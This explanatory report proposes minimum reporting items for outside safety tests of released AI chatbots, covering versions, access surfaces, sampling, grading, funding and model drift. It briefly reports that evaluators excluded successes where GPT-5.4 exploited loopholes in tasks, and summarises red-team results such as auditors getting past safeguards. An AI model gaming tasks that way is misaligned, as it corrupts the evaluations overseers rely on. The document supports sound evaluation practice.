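# Minimum reporting standards for outside safety tests of AI models after launch

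## What outside safety tests are and why their reports are disputed

An outside safety test is a test of a released AI model by people who do not work for the company that makes it and who have the same access as any customer or user. Journalists, academics, campaign groups, security firms and public auditors run such tests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots using accounts for invented 13-year-old boys and found that eight would help plan violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* how investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress, got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms.

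Most readers see these results as a number in a headline. The number's meaning depends on details of the test that a headline has no room for. If the full report also omits those details, the tester and the developer can each defend a different account of what happened, and nobody else can settle the dispute.

### How an outside test works

A tester starts with a concern, for example that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and writes a set of prompts (user inputs, usually text) to test for it. The tester sends the prompts, saves the answers, applies a rule to decide which answers are unsafe, and publishes the count. A sample is one answer, or one conversation if the test runs over several turns. The failure rate is the share of samples judged unsafe under the tester's rule.

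Testers use a product, and the model is only one part of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, defines a model in its glossary as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. It defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. To turn a model into a chatbot, a company typically adds content filters and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message and is usually hidden from the user. Some products also have a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. Customers who write their own software can bypass the chat app and send prompts through an application programming interface (API).

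The access surface, meaning the route a tester uses to reach the model, can change the result substantially. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared chat apps with APIs and found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the app than through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the overall gap was smaller and went the other way, with more of the harmful behaviours in the app. Readers therefore cannot adjust API results by assuming that the app is safer.

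Test results also depend on chance. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely pieces more likely to be picked. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and a dangerous answer on the next. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer one time in ten, a tester has a 90% chance of missing the problem with one try and about a 35% chance with ten.

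Refusals come from safeguards, which developers add to stop a system causing harm. Some are trained into the model, and others are separate filters around it. An outside tester sees only the final answer and often cannot tell which safeguard caused a refusal.

A grader then decides which answers are unsafe. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another language model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes using language models as graders for many of the institute's automated tests. Subject experts write the marking scheme, and staff calibrate the automatic grader against scores from human experts. A newspaper, by contrast, may have one reporter read the answers.

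A test's configuration is the full set of conditions it runs under: model version, access surface, system prompt, tools, settings and safeguards. A failure rate measured in one configuration may not hold in another, even if both have the same brand name.

### How an invited evaluation differs

Developers also give selected third parties special access, often before release. In the press, these invited evaluations can look much like outside tests, but the testers work under quite different conditions.

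The most obvious difference is access. An outside tester of a commercial chatbot can send inputs and study the outputs, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access. White-box access also covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), internal activity and architecture. Invited evaluators usually get something in between. The AI Security Institute asks for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse, control over whether safeguards are on or off, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning text and written answers about risk. Such access lets an evaluator separate the model's abilities from the effects of its safeguards, while an outside tester sees the two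 combined.

But invited evaluators have limited time, because much of their work has to fit between the model's completion and its launch. The AI Security Institute allows a few days for light automated tests, one to two weeks for tests with some manual work, and several weeks for the deepest kind, in which experts search by hand for ways to make the model fail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes more than 20 business days for its most generous access level. The developer largely decides the terms. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large AI developers, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes members engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". An outside tester has no launch date to meet and can take months, although the product may change in the meantime.

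The biggest difference is who controls publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. An outside tester needs no such approval, but the developer may not have caught mistakes or confirmed which model was answering before publication, so the published report has to provide that information itself.

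The same organisation can test models with or without the developer's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 as partnerships with a developer and three as having "no company involvement". All three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can get white-box access to those models without an invitation.

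### Six unsafe answers out of twenty

Suppose a reporter sends 20 prompts about medicines to a popular chatbot and judges 6 of the answers unsafe. The headline reads "Chatbot gives dangerous advice 30% of the time". The reporter has made nothing up, but a reader would struggle to tell what the 30% refers to.

A chatbot's name identifies a product, and the developer can change the model, system prompt or filters behind it without changing the name. Readers therefore need to know which model answered, on what day, and whether the reporter used the phone app, the API or another company's product built on the same model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports the finding in its title and cites earlier work in which identical prompts drew different responses from bare model calls and from real users' accounts, because chatbots personalise their answers.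 A chatbot may therefore respond differently to a reporter whose account history contains months of questions about drug safety than to someone with a new account.

The same headline of 6 failures in 20 prompts can also describe very different failure rates, depending on how many times the reporter sent each prompt. If the reporter sent each prompt once, 30% of the answers were unsafe. But the reporter may have sent each prompt five times and counted it as a failure if any of the five answers was unsafe. In that case, if all the prompts are equally risky and the tries are independent, a failure rate of only about 7% per answer would produce 6 failed prompts out of 20 on average, since 1 − 0.93⁵ is roughly 0.30.

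Professional testers leave this gap too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites Anthropic's published report on its model Claude 2, which lists four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

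The grading is just as open to dispute. The reporter alone, a doctor or another chatbot may have judged the six answers unsafe. If two of those six were borderline, and so were two of the answers that passed, a stricter or more lenient grader could have reported anywhere from 4 to 8 unsafe answers, or 20% to 40%.

The last question is whether the developer could reproduce the result. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test may take a near-identical model version and full documentation, "from exact prompts to scoring rubrics", and that temperature settings and the models' built-in randomness can shift results even then. The reporter may have a decent reason not to publish the prompts, since they could help people who want the same answers. But a developer that receives neither the prompts nor the answers cannot find the fault or show that there was none. It can only say that the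 test does not reflect normal use, which may be true but cannot be checked by anyone.

### Whether a failure can happen and how often it does

The reporter's story mixes the claim that the chatbot can give dangerous advice about medicines with the claim that it does so 30% of the time. These claims need different evidence, and much of the argument over outside tests comes from people treating evidence for the first as if it supported the second.

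One real example is enough to support the first claim. The tester has to show the prompt, the answer and the configuration, and preferably reproduce the result. Kaur measures the strength of such a finding as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report a failure from a model that could not produce one (for example, because of a grading error or a mix-up over which product was answering). If ε is 5%, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 20. A test with no failures barely changes those odds, because a model that fails very rarely will usually pass too.

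A claim about a rate also needs a stated set of prompts, a count of samples, a fixed grading rule and some reason to think the prompts resemble the use in question. Kaur argues that a harm rate depends on the model and on the procedure for drawing out failures, the scoring rule, the kind of threat being tested and the sampling, so a change in any of these can change the rate while the model stays the same. The choice of prompts matters a great deal. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The reporter's 30% is a share of 20 prompts that the reporter chose, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get dangerous advice.

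The same result can support one of the two claims and count against the other. Suppose a test of 520 prompts, with one answer each, finds one unsafe answer. This shows that the failure can happen. But a model that fails on 1% of such prompts would produce about five failures on average, and one that fails on 0.5% would produce between two and three. By Kaur's figures, finding only one shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven.

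Failure rates are also hard to report when testers adapt their questions as they go. A reporter who rewords a question a hundred times, each time in response to the last answer, may well find a real and serious failure. Kaur counts the whole effort as one trial rather than a hundred, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. It would therefore be wrong to report that the model failed "one in a hundred" times or "every time we tried".

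Rankings of chatbots are even less reliable unless the tester has kept the conditions the same. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that are not comparable, or on measurements that do not capture what they are supposed to.

### Reporting standards and testing standards

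Two kinds of standard could address these problems. A reporting standard lists what a tester must disclose, such as the model version or the number of samples. A testing standard specifies how to run the test, such as how many samples to take or how to check the grader.

Medicine has long experience with the first kind. Since 1996, a guideline called CONSORT has set out the minimum a report of a randomised trial should contain. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current version, has 30 items and does not tell researchers how to design or analyse a trial. It opens with a remark by the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". There is some evidence that such lists help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT published reports that were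 more complete on 25 of 27 items. They add that this does not prove cause and effect, and journals that endorse a guideline may well be more careful to begin with.

AI has examples of both kinds. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and state that it addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has gone further towards a testing standard with a draft guide to running automated tests of language models, which it released for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A testing standard is harder to agree on while the methods are unsettled, and the AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Testers can already record the date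 and the model version, however.

A fully reported test can still be a bad one, but full reporting can help readers find its errors. Suppose the reporter publishes the model version, the day, the app, all 20 prompts with their answers, the number of tries per prompt (one), and the grading rule. The rule counts any answer that names a dose as unsafe, and four of the six "dangerous" answers only repeat the dose on the packet. A pharmacist who reads the story can find the error in an afternoon and correct the count to two.

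## The published checklists and the items they share

In 2025 and 2026, researchers, government bodies and one developer published seven documents that list what a report on an AI test should contain. None legally binds outside testers or deals specifically with journalists or academics who test a released model uninvited. But the documents overlap enough to support a short list of minimum reporting items for outside tests.

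### Who wrote the checklists and for which testers

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, has the most detailed criteria. They work at organisations including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat that makes a test relevant, the construction and grading of the test, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the model's scores, a baseline such as human scores, and the interpretation of the results.

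STREAM sets criteria for model reports, the documents in which developers describe their own safety tests at launch. Version 1 covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on chemistry and biology. A campaign group's test of whether a chatbot helps teenagers plan violence falls outside that scope, but several criteria would suit the group's report unchanged, such as stating the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test. STREAM's method for handling dangerous details would also suit it. A developer leaves them out of the public report, shows them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. An outside tester could do the same if it found an institute willing to read the material.

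*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a wider scope, covering tests by developers or outsiders, before or after release. It draws on 25 earlier papers and interviews with specialists. A completed card describes who the testers are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Two features limit the checklist's use for outside tests. Staufer and colleagues define an audit as systematic work by an organisation, which excludes ad hoc tests by individuals. They also refer readers to other guides for the technical details of each kind of test, so the checklist has no question about temperature or the number of samples. They offer it as "a flexible guide rather than a rigid requirement".

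*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that spares testers most of the form-filling. It gathers benchmark results from public sources, combines them with information about the benchmark and the model, and shows readers which details are missing. The team based its framework on a review of 52 papers and refined the tool through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. A newspaper's investigation would appear in the database only if somebody converted it into the right format.

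NIST released its draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the draft, and NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary. The guide is mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, including third parties. It focuses on what models can do. In comments on the draft, Princeton researchers urged NIST to widen that focus, and The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommended that NIST recognise behavioural safety as a separate field of testing.

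A final version apparently still did not exist in July 2026, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* linked to the initial draft. The network consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. Its document expressly addresses third-party evaluators, but it excludes tests of safeguards, even automated tests of whether a model refuses, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Those exclusions cover most of the outside tests that reach the news, including the ones by the US auditors and by the campaigners who posed as 13-year-olds. Much of the document also concerns how to run a test, which makes it closer to a testing standard than to a reporting standard.

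The best fit for outside tests is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a short blog post from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is part of the federal department ISED. It is intended for independent researchers as well as developers, third-party evaluators and government agencies. It proposes that all of them report, at minimum, the intent of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also covers adversarial tests, in which the tester tries to make the model fail. It doesn't specifically address testing without an invitation, and it has no legal force. The post links to a report template from the US centre as an example of a growing practice, but adds that templates must stay flexible.

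OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is the only one of the seven checklists from a developer. It recommends that reports on advanced models describe the claim, the content of the test, the system, the time and attempts allowed, the methods for drawing out the behaviour, and the checks for misleading results. In one example of such a check, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after excluding successes in which the model had exploited a loophole in the task.

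METR was invited to do that work, as were the other evaluators whose tests of OpenAI's models appear in the playbook. OpenAI also has a stake in how people test its products, and its list has no item on who paid for a test or when the developer learned of the findings.

The closest thing to a legal duty is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, as the International Network notes. Staufer and colleagues describe the code as not strictly binding. Developers still have an incentive to follow it, because those that do can presume that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but outside testers have no such incentive.

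### Eight items for a minimum list

The table gives a minimum list of items for reports of outside tests. The list is drawn from the published checklists, and no standards body, government or developer has adopted it. "Yes" means that a checklist includes the item, and "partly" means that it includes part of the item or covers it under a broader heading. The table omits the NIST draft because its wording may change, and the International Network's document builds on that draft.

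| Item | STREAM | Audit cards | Evaluation Cards | International Network | ISED | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version and dates | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Access surface and system prompt | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Sampling settings | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Numbers of prompts and samples | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
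| Grader and its validation | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Disclosure to the developer | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Funding and ties | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |

The claim is the only item that all six checklists fully cover. All six also address the identity of the model, but none lists the dates of testing among the things to report. The International Network comes closest, since its glossary includes timestamps among the data that can accompany a test's logs. The checklists probably omit dates because of who they are for. A developer testing a fixed version of its own model before launch has little need to record the day, but a reporter using a phone app may have no better evidence of which version answered. The same goes for the access surface, since benchmarks usually run through an API and a checklist for them has little reason to distinguish the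 API from the app.

Disclosure to the developer has the weakest support. Staufer and colleagues ask who will receive which findings, and ISED notes that developers may need detailed results to fix a problem, but neither requires the tester to state what the developer received and when. A developer that tests its own model has nobody to notify, and an invited evaluator is already in contact with the developer. The case for including this item therefore rests mainly on separate proposals about reporting flaws in AI systems.

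### How much published results leave out

Two surveys have measured how often reports of benchmark results omit such details. They indicate the field's general reporting habits but don't directly measure omissions in outside tests of safeguards.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses the STREAM criteria to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests in these reports, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they gave the companies a chance to object before finalizing the results.

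The paper found that 16 of 23 criteria were met at least partly in at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met any of the remaining seven. None gave an example test question, a full account of how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusions wrong. The reporting on any single test met fewer criteria than the three reports combined. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

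One of their examples shows how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a test about fixing problems in virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later published a recommended version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but a reader would not have known that an easier format might hide an improvement.

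The study's three authors had all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the results don't show whether the standard has changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers chose these reports because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published no report for their main models, or too little to compare.

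Ghosh and colleagues ran their software on 101,843 results by the count in their abstract (101,955 in the body of the paper), covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method. For each combination, they checked whether the record included the few settings another tester would need to rerun the test. At least one was missing in 96.5% of cases. Temperature was missing in 93.9%, and the limit on answer length in 95.6%.

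Developers did worse than third parties on this measure. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which the database held results from both, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' records contained 16.6% on average. Missing settings matter most when results conflict. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for random variation, but readers cannot tell without the settings.

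Ghosh and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, or about three of 28 fields. This figure probably understates how much documentation exists, because the software takes much of its information about benchmarks from a separate collection of descriptions and found a match for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore had no matching description, even if its creators had published a long paper about it. Some of the missing settings may also have been published elsewhere, such as a temperature setting in a developer's PDF that never reached the database. The survey is better evidence of what a reader can find in one place than of what testers have left unreported.

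### Stating the claim

A claim is what a tester wants readers to accept based on the test. It should name the behaviour, the system and the kind of user. ISED recommends that testers say whether a test represents a typical user, a specialist or a malicious user, because results from one group may not apply to another.

A full claim for the reporter's test of a chatbot on medicines would be: "On 3 March, the free phone app recommended an unsafe dose in reply to 6 of 20 questions that a reporter wrote to resemble those of worried parents, with one try per question." This is too long for a headline, but it fits in the story's second paragraph and makes clear that the reporter did not test the paid version or measure how often real parents get such answers.

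OpenAI's playbook distinguishes three kinds of claims: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack, and that one model does better than another under equal conditions. Outside testers make all three. Many also make claims about what a system tends to do when nobody is attacking it, which the playbook expressly leaves out. Examples include tests of whether a chatbot encourages a user's delusions and the reporter's test of medical advice. The playbook is therefore least helpful for some of the tests that matter most to ordinary users.

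A test result also depends on how much effort the tester made. OpenAI cites a test of hacking skills in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score measures performance under that budget and should not be taken as the limit of what the model can do. The same applies to safeguard tests. A reporter who gives up after an afternoon without getting an unsafe answer has learned little about what a determined attacker could do, and a team of specialists that succeeds after three weeks hasn't shown that a curious teenager would. On the second point, OpenAI warns that a test with too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is.

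Finally, a claim is more convincing if the tester decided beforehand what would count against it. STREAM's criteria include which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the developer registered its conditions in advance. The International Network considers such preregistration best practice. It seems to be rare, since the database of Ghosh and colleagues held no link to a preregistered plan for any benchmark. An outside tester can do a simple version with little effort. Before sending the first prompt, the reporter could email an editor the 20 questions, the definition of an unsafe answer, and the number of unsafe answers below which there would be no story. The dated email would show that the reporter had not changed the threshold afterwards.

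This works less well for exploratory tests, in which the tester does not know what to look for. In that case, the tester can say that the finding came from exploration and, if possible, confirm it with a new set of prompts.

### Declaring funding and ties

Staufer and colleagues have the most complete set of questions about money and relationships, including whether the tester has a relationship with the company under test, has taken payment from it before or has a financial interest in the result, and whether a contract limits what the tester may publish. ISED's shorter version covers the tester's relationship with the developer and interests in the evaluation.

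Outside testers may have an incentive to find flaws, whereas the usual worry is that a tester who depends on a developer will go easy on it. A security firm may sell a filter that would block the failures it reports, a campaign group may want a law that a bad result would help to pass, and a newspaper may be suing the developer over copyright. Staufer and colleagues include a question about whether the testers had such incentives. An incentive does not make a finding false, and people with a reason to look for a problem are often the ones who find it, but it affects what a sensible reader will want to check. For example, if the security firm both chose the prompts and graded the answers, the reader has good reason to ask for the answers themselves.

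Current reports rarely contain this information. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and third parties, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). Process integrity, which covers how testers are selected and paid, averaged 0.15, the lowest of all the categories. Access and resources averaged 0.35, and the scope of the test averaged 1.25. Only three of the 20 reports gave any details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly for the people who had supplied human scores for comparison. Only 8 of the 21 laws, policies and other frameworks in the review required or recommended that reports cover process integrity.

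One interviewee, who develops tests at an AI company, attributed missing details about testers to lack of time and to a belief that the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. That belief is reasonable when readers can rerun the test, but much less so for tests of commercial chatbots, because the developer may have changed the product and the tester may have withheld the prompts for safety. Readers then have to rely partly on the tester, so they need to know who that is.

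For most outside tests, the declaration would take three or four sentences. The tester would state who paid for the work, whether the developer or a competitor supplied money or free access, whether the tester sells or campaigns for anything the result would help, and whether the tester is in a legal dispute with the developer. "None" is a useful answer because silence could mean either that there are no ties or that nobody thought to mention them. Readers will seldom be able to verify the answers, as Staufer and colleagues concede about disclosures in general, but publishing a false statement is riskier for the tester than omitting one.

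### The burden on small testers

The main objection to all these lists is their length. STREAM has 28 criteria, and the audit-card checklist has about 70 questions. A large evaluator can assign someone to complete them, but a freelance journalist or a doctoral student cannot. Staufer and colleagues accept that their cards take time that people often lack, and that small organisations and urgent tests would suffer most. The International Network calls it an open question which items evaluators should prioritise when resources are short. If long requirements discouraged small testers, a larger share of what the public hears would come from developers and the evaluators they invite.

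People may also fill in a long form badly. Ghosh and colleagues argue that checklists are mentally demanding, duplicate work teams have already done, and have not been widely adopted. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches encourage gaming. A completed form can also look more impressive than the test behind it. Under the scoring rules Staufer and colleagues used for their survey, a report that disclosed and justified the absence of any review would get full marks for that item. Those marks fairly measure openness, but a reader who saw only the score could easily mistake it for a sign of quality.

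For outside tests, it makes more sense to base reporting requirements on the claim than on what is at stake, because a student and a national audit office may test the same chatbot and draw very different conclusions. Proposals usually go by the stakes. ISED, for example, proposes that disclosure be proportionate to the impact and risk of the system under test. A tester who claims that a failure can happen needs only one documented and dated example, plus a line about funding and a line about what the developer received. A tester who publishes a percentage also needs to report the number of samples and how the grader was validated, and a ranking also requires evidence that the testing conditions were equal.

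Most of these items take little work to report because the tester already knows them. A reporter knows which app answered, on what day, how many times each question was asked and who paid for the test. Repeated samples and a second opinion on the grading take more work, but they are manageable for a small test. Twenty questions asked five times each produce 100 answers, which a pharmacist could regrade in under three and a half hours at two minutes per answer. That is a real burden for a freelancer, but a modest one for a newspaper that plans to tell its readers a product is dangerous.

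A tester can also withhold details and still follow a short checklist. A tester who fears that the prompts would help people do harm can describe them in general terms, state that they are being withheld and say who has seen them. Ghosh and colleagues likewise treat a partly completed card as useful. They mark the gaps for the reader and set no pass mark.

Matching the requirements to the strength of the claim leaves a loophole. A tester could make a modest claim in the report, document only what that claim requires, and then put a percentage or a ranking in the press release. The requirements therefore have to depend on the strongest claim the tester makes anywhere in public, including in the headline.

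## Identifying the system that was tested

A product name such as ChatGPT or Gemini covers several systems, and a user can get answers from more than one in a single conversation. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested both apps through free accounts in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's app used a small model, GPT-5.3-mini, for about 93% of its answers and the stronger GPT-5.5 for the rest. It sometimes switched from GPT-5.5 to the small model partway through a conversation. Gemini's app used one model about 60% of the time and a lighter one for the rest.

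If the researchers had written only "ChatGPT", OpenAI's staff would not have known which model to check. Developers do raise the question of which model was tested. Google, for example, responded to one outside test by saying that the test had used an older Gemini model. Outside testers cannot learn everything about a commercial system, but they can record the details they could see and note which ones they could not.

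### Eight layers behind a product name

The broadest layer is the model family. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, users on the Free and Go plans cannot use Sol. App users can often see a model label in a menu, but it may not identify the model that answered. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI began moving paying users who hit a usage limit to GPT-5.4 mini, which the menu does not list. Only the developer has logs showing which model wrote each answer. The tester should copy the label exactly, keep a screenshot and add "model not confirmed by the developer".

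Within a family, developers release snapshots, which are fixed copies of a model, often with a date in the name. An alias is a name that the developer can switch from one snapshot to another. API testers can record the name they chose, but if it is an alias, they may not know which snapshot produced the responses. Most app testers never see a snapshot name. "Snapshot unknown" is an acceptable entry if the test date is also recorded.

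The reasoning setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. OpenAI lists seven values for its API, from "none" to "max", although not every model supports all of them. Someone testing through the API can set the value and report it. Someone testing through the app sees at most a label such as "Standard" or "Extended", and the developer decides how much thinking that label means. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally reduced it for Extended as well. It corrected the mistake on 4 February. A tester who used Extended in late January would have recorded the right label but tested a model that was thinking less than usual.

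System prompts are easy to report in an API test because the tester writes them or sends none. For example, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), an audit of 17 models' replies in conversations about suicide, reports using no system prompt, a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 5,000 tokens per reply, with testing in September 2026. In an app, the developer's prompt is usually hidden and can change at any time, as it did on 22 January 2026, when OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. Anthropic, however, publishes the prompts for its apps, including the one for Claude Fable 5. An app tester can cite a published prompt with its date, or write "developer's default, text unseen" if the prompt is hidden.

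Tools and memory can bring in material that the tester never typed, such as web pages or facts from old conversations. The tester can see the switches for these features but cannot always turn them off. Steel and colleagues found that all four apps they tested stored memories across conversations, and that testers often could not disable this. They searched their transcripts for references to earlier chats and found none, but memory could still have influenced answers in ways the transcripts didn't show. The report should list each switch and its setting, say whether every conversation started in a new chat, and name any feature that the tester could not turn off.

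Some safety filters leave clear evidence when they block a prompt or an answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters that can decline requests. When they do, the API returns a refusal marker, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes. In Amazon's cloud service, the response also includes the category of restriction, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Mythos 5 has the same specifications and price but lacks these filters, so a tester who confused the two names would describe the wrong safety system. In an app, the user may see a block notice, an answer that stops halfway or an ordinary polite refusal. Only the developer knows the filter's thresholds and whether a silent filter acted. Testers should therefore record what appeared on the screen and not guess which layer caused it.

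Account type includes the subscription plan, the age of the account and the user's stated age. Testers know what date of birth they entered, but not how the product classified them. Steel and colleagues found that none of the four products verified age at sign-up. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as stated age, time of day and patterns of use, and it applies teen restrictions if the estimate is uncertain. So an account for an invented 13-year-old may not be treated like a typical teenager's, and a reporter's new adult account could get teen settings. No company in the audit had published error rates for these estimates. The entry should give the plan, the stated age and any visible teen setting, followed by "age classification unknown".

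The last layer is country and language. Some protections depend on local law. Anthropic, for example, uses app-store age checks that exist only in certain US states, and Meta restricts Meta AI's memory features in Europe but not in Canada. Testers know where they were and what language they used, but not which regional rules the product applied. Language can matter a lot for one model and little for another. In the Canadian audit, attacks through the API succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash in 77% of English runs and 47% of French runs, and against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0% and 3%.

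### How a system changes under a fixed name

Pinning a version means requesting a snapshot that the developer has promised not to change. These promises vary between developers, and even between similar model names. Anthropic says that from its 4.6 generation onwards, each model name refers to one snapshot whose weights and configuration it does not update. Earlier names without a date are aliases for the newest snapshot. The name "claude-sonnet-4-6" therefore identifies a fixed snapshot, but the similar name "claude-sonnet-4-5" does not.

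Google says its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". It also offers "latest" aliases, which it moves to each new release after emailing customers two weeks' notice. A copy of Google's release log on the website Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows that the alias "gemini-flash-latest" moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. A tester who ran the same code with that alias on 18 and 20 May would have tested two different models.

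OpenAI's API alias "chat-latest" is meant to follow ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records its release on 28 May 2026 and new snapshots on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. OpenAI also changed which model the alias follows, from the Instant model used in ChatGPT in June to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers by August. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user had already asked for a dated version of GPT-5's chat model whose behaviour would not change after researchers had published their results.

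The software around a model can change even when the model's name is not an alias. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a fault in how images reached both models, without changing their names, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

Pinned versions also disappear eventually. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates for old models, and Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5 until at least 9 June 2027. Access can end sooner for new testers. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. The models still ran, but a researcher with a new account could not repeat someone else's test. Testers who expect a challenge to their results should save the full transcripts, because the system may be gone by then.

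### Measured drift and the need for two dates

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found a large change in behaviour under a single model name. It compared two rounds of tests on the API model "gpt-5-chat-latest", in which a second language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, GPT-5's harmful behaviours outnumbered its helpful ones by about ten to one. In early October, the helpful behaviours outnumbered the harmful ones by a similar ratio. Both rounds used the same 14 opening prompts and the same automatic grader. An older model, GPT-4o, scored roughly the same in both rounds, which makes a change in the test a less likely explanation.

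OpenAI may have caused the reversal deliberately. In its release notes for 3 October 2025, it announced an update to GPT-5 Instant meant to help the model recognise and support people in distress. But OpenAI described a gradual rollout in ChatGPT and did not say when the API alias changed. "Early October" could also be before or after the announcement, and exact test dates would at least have shown which.

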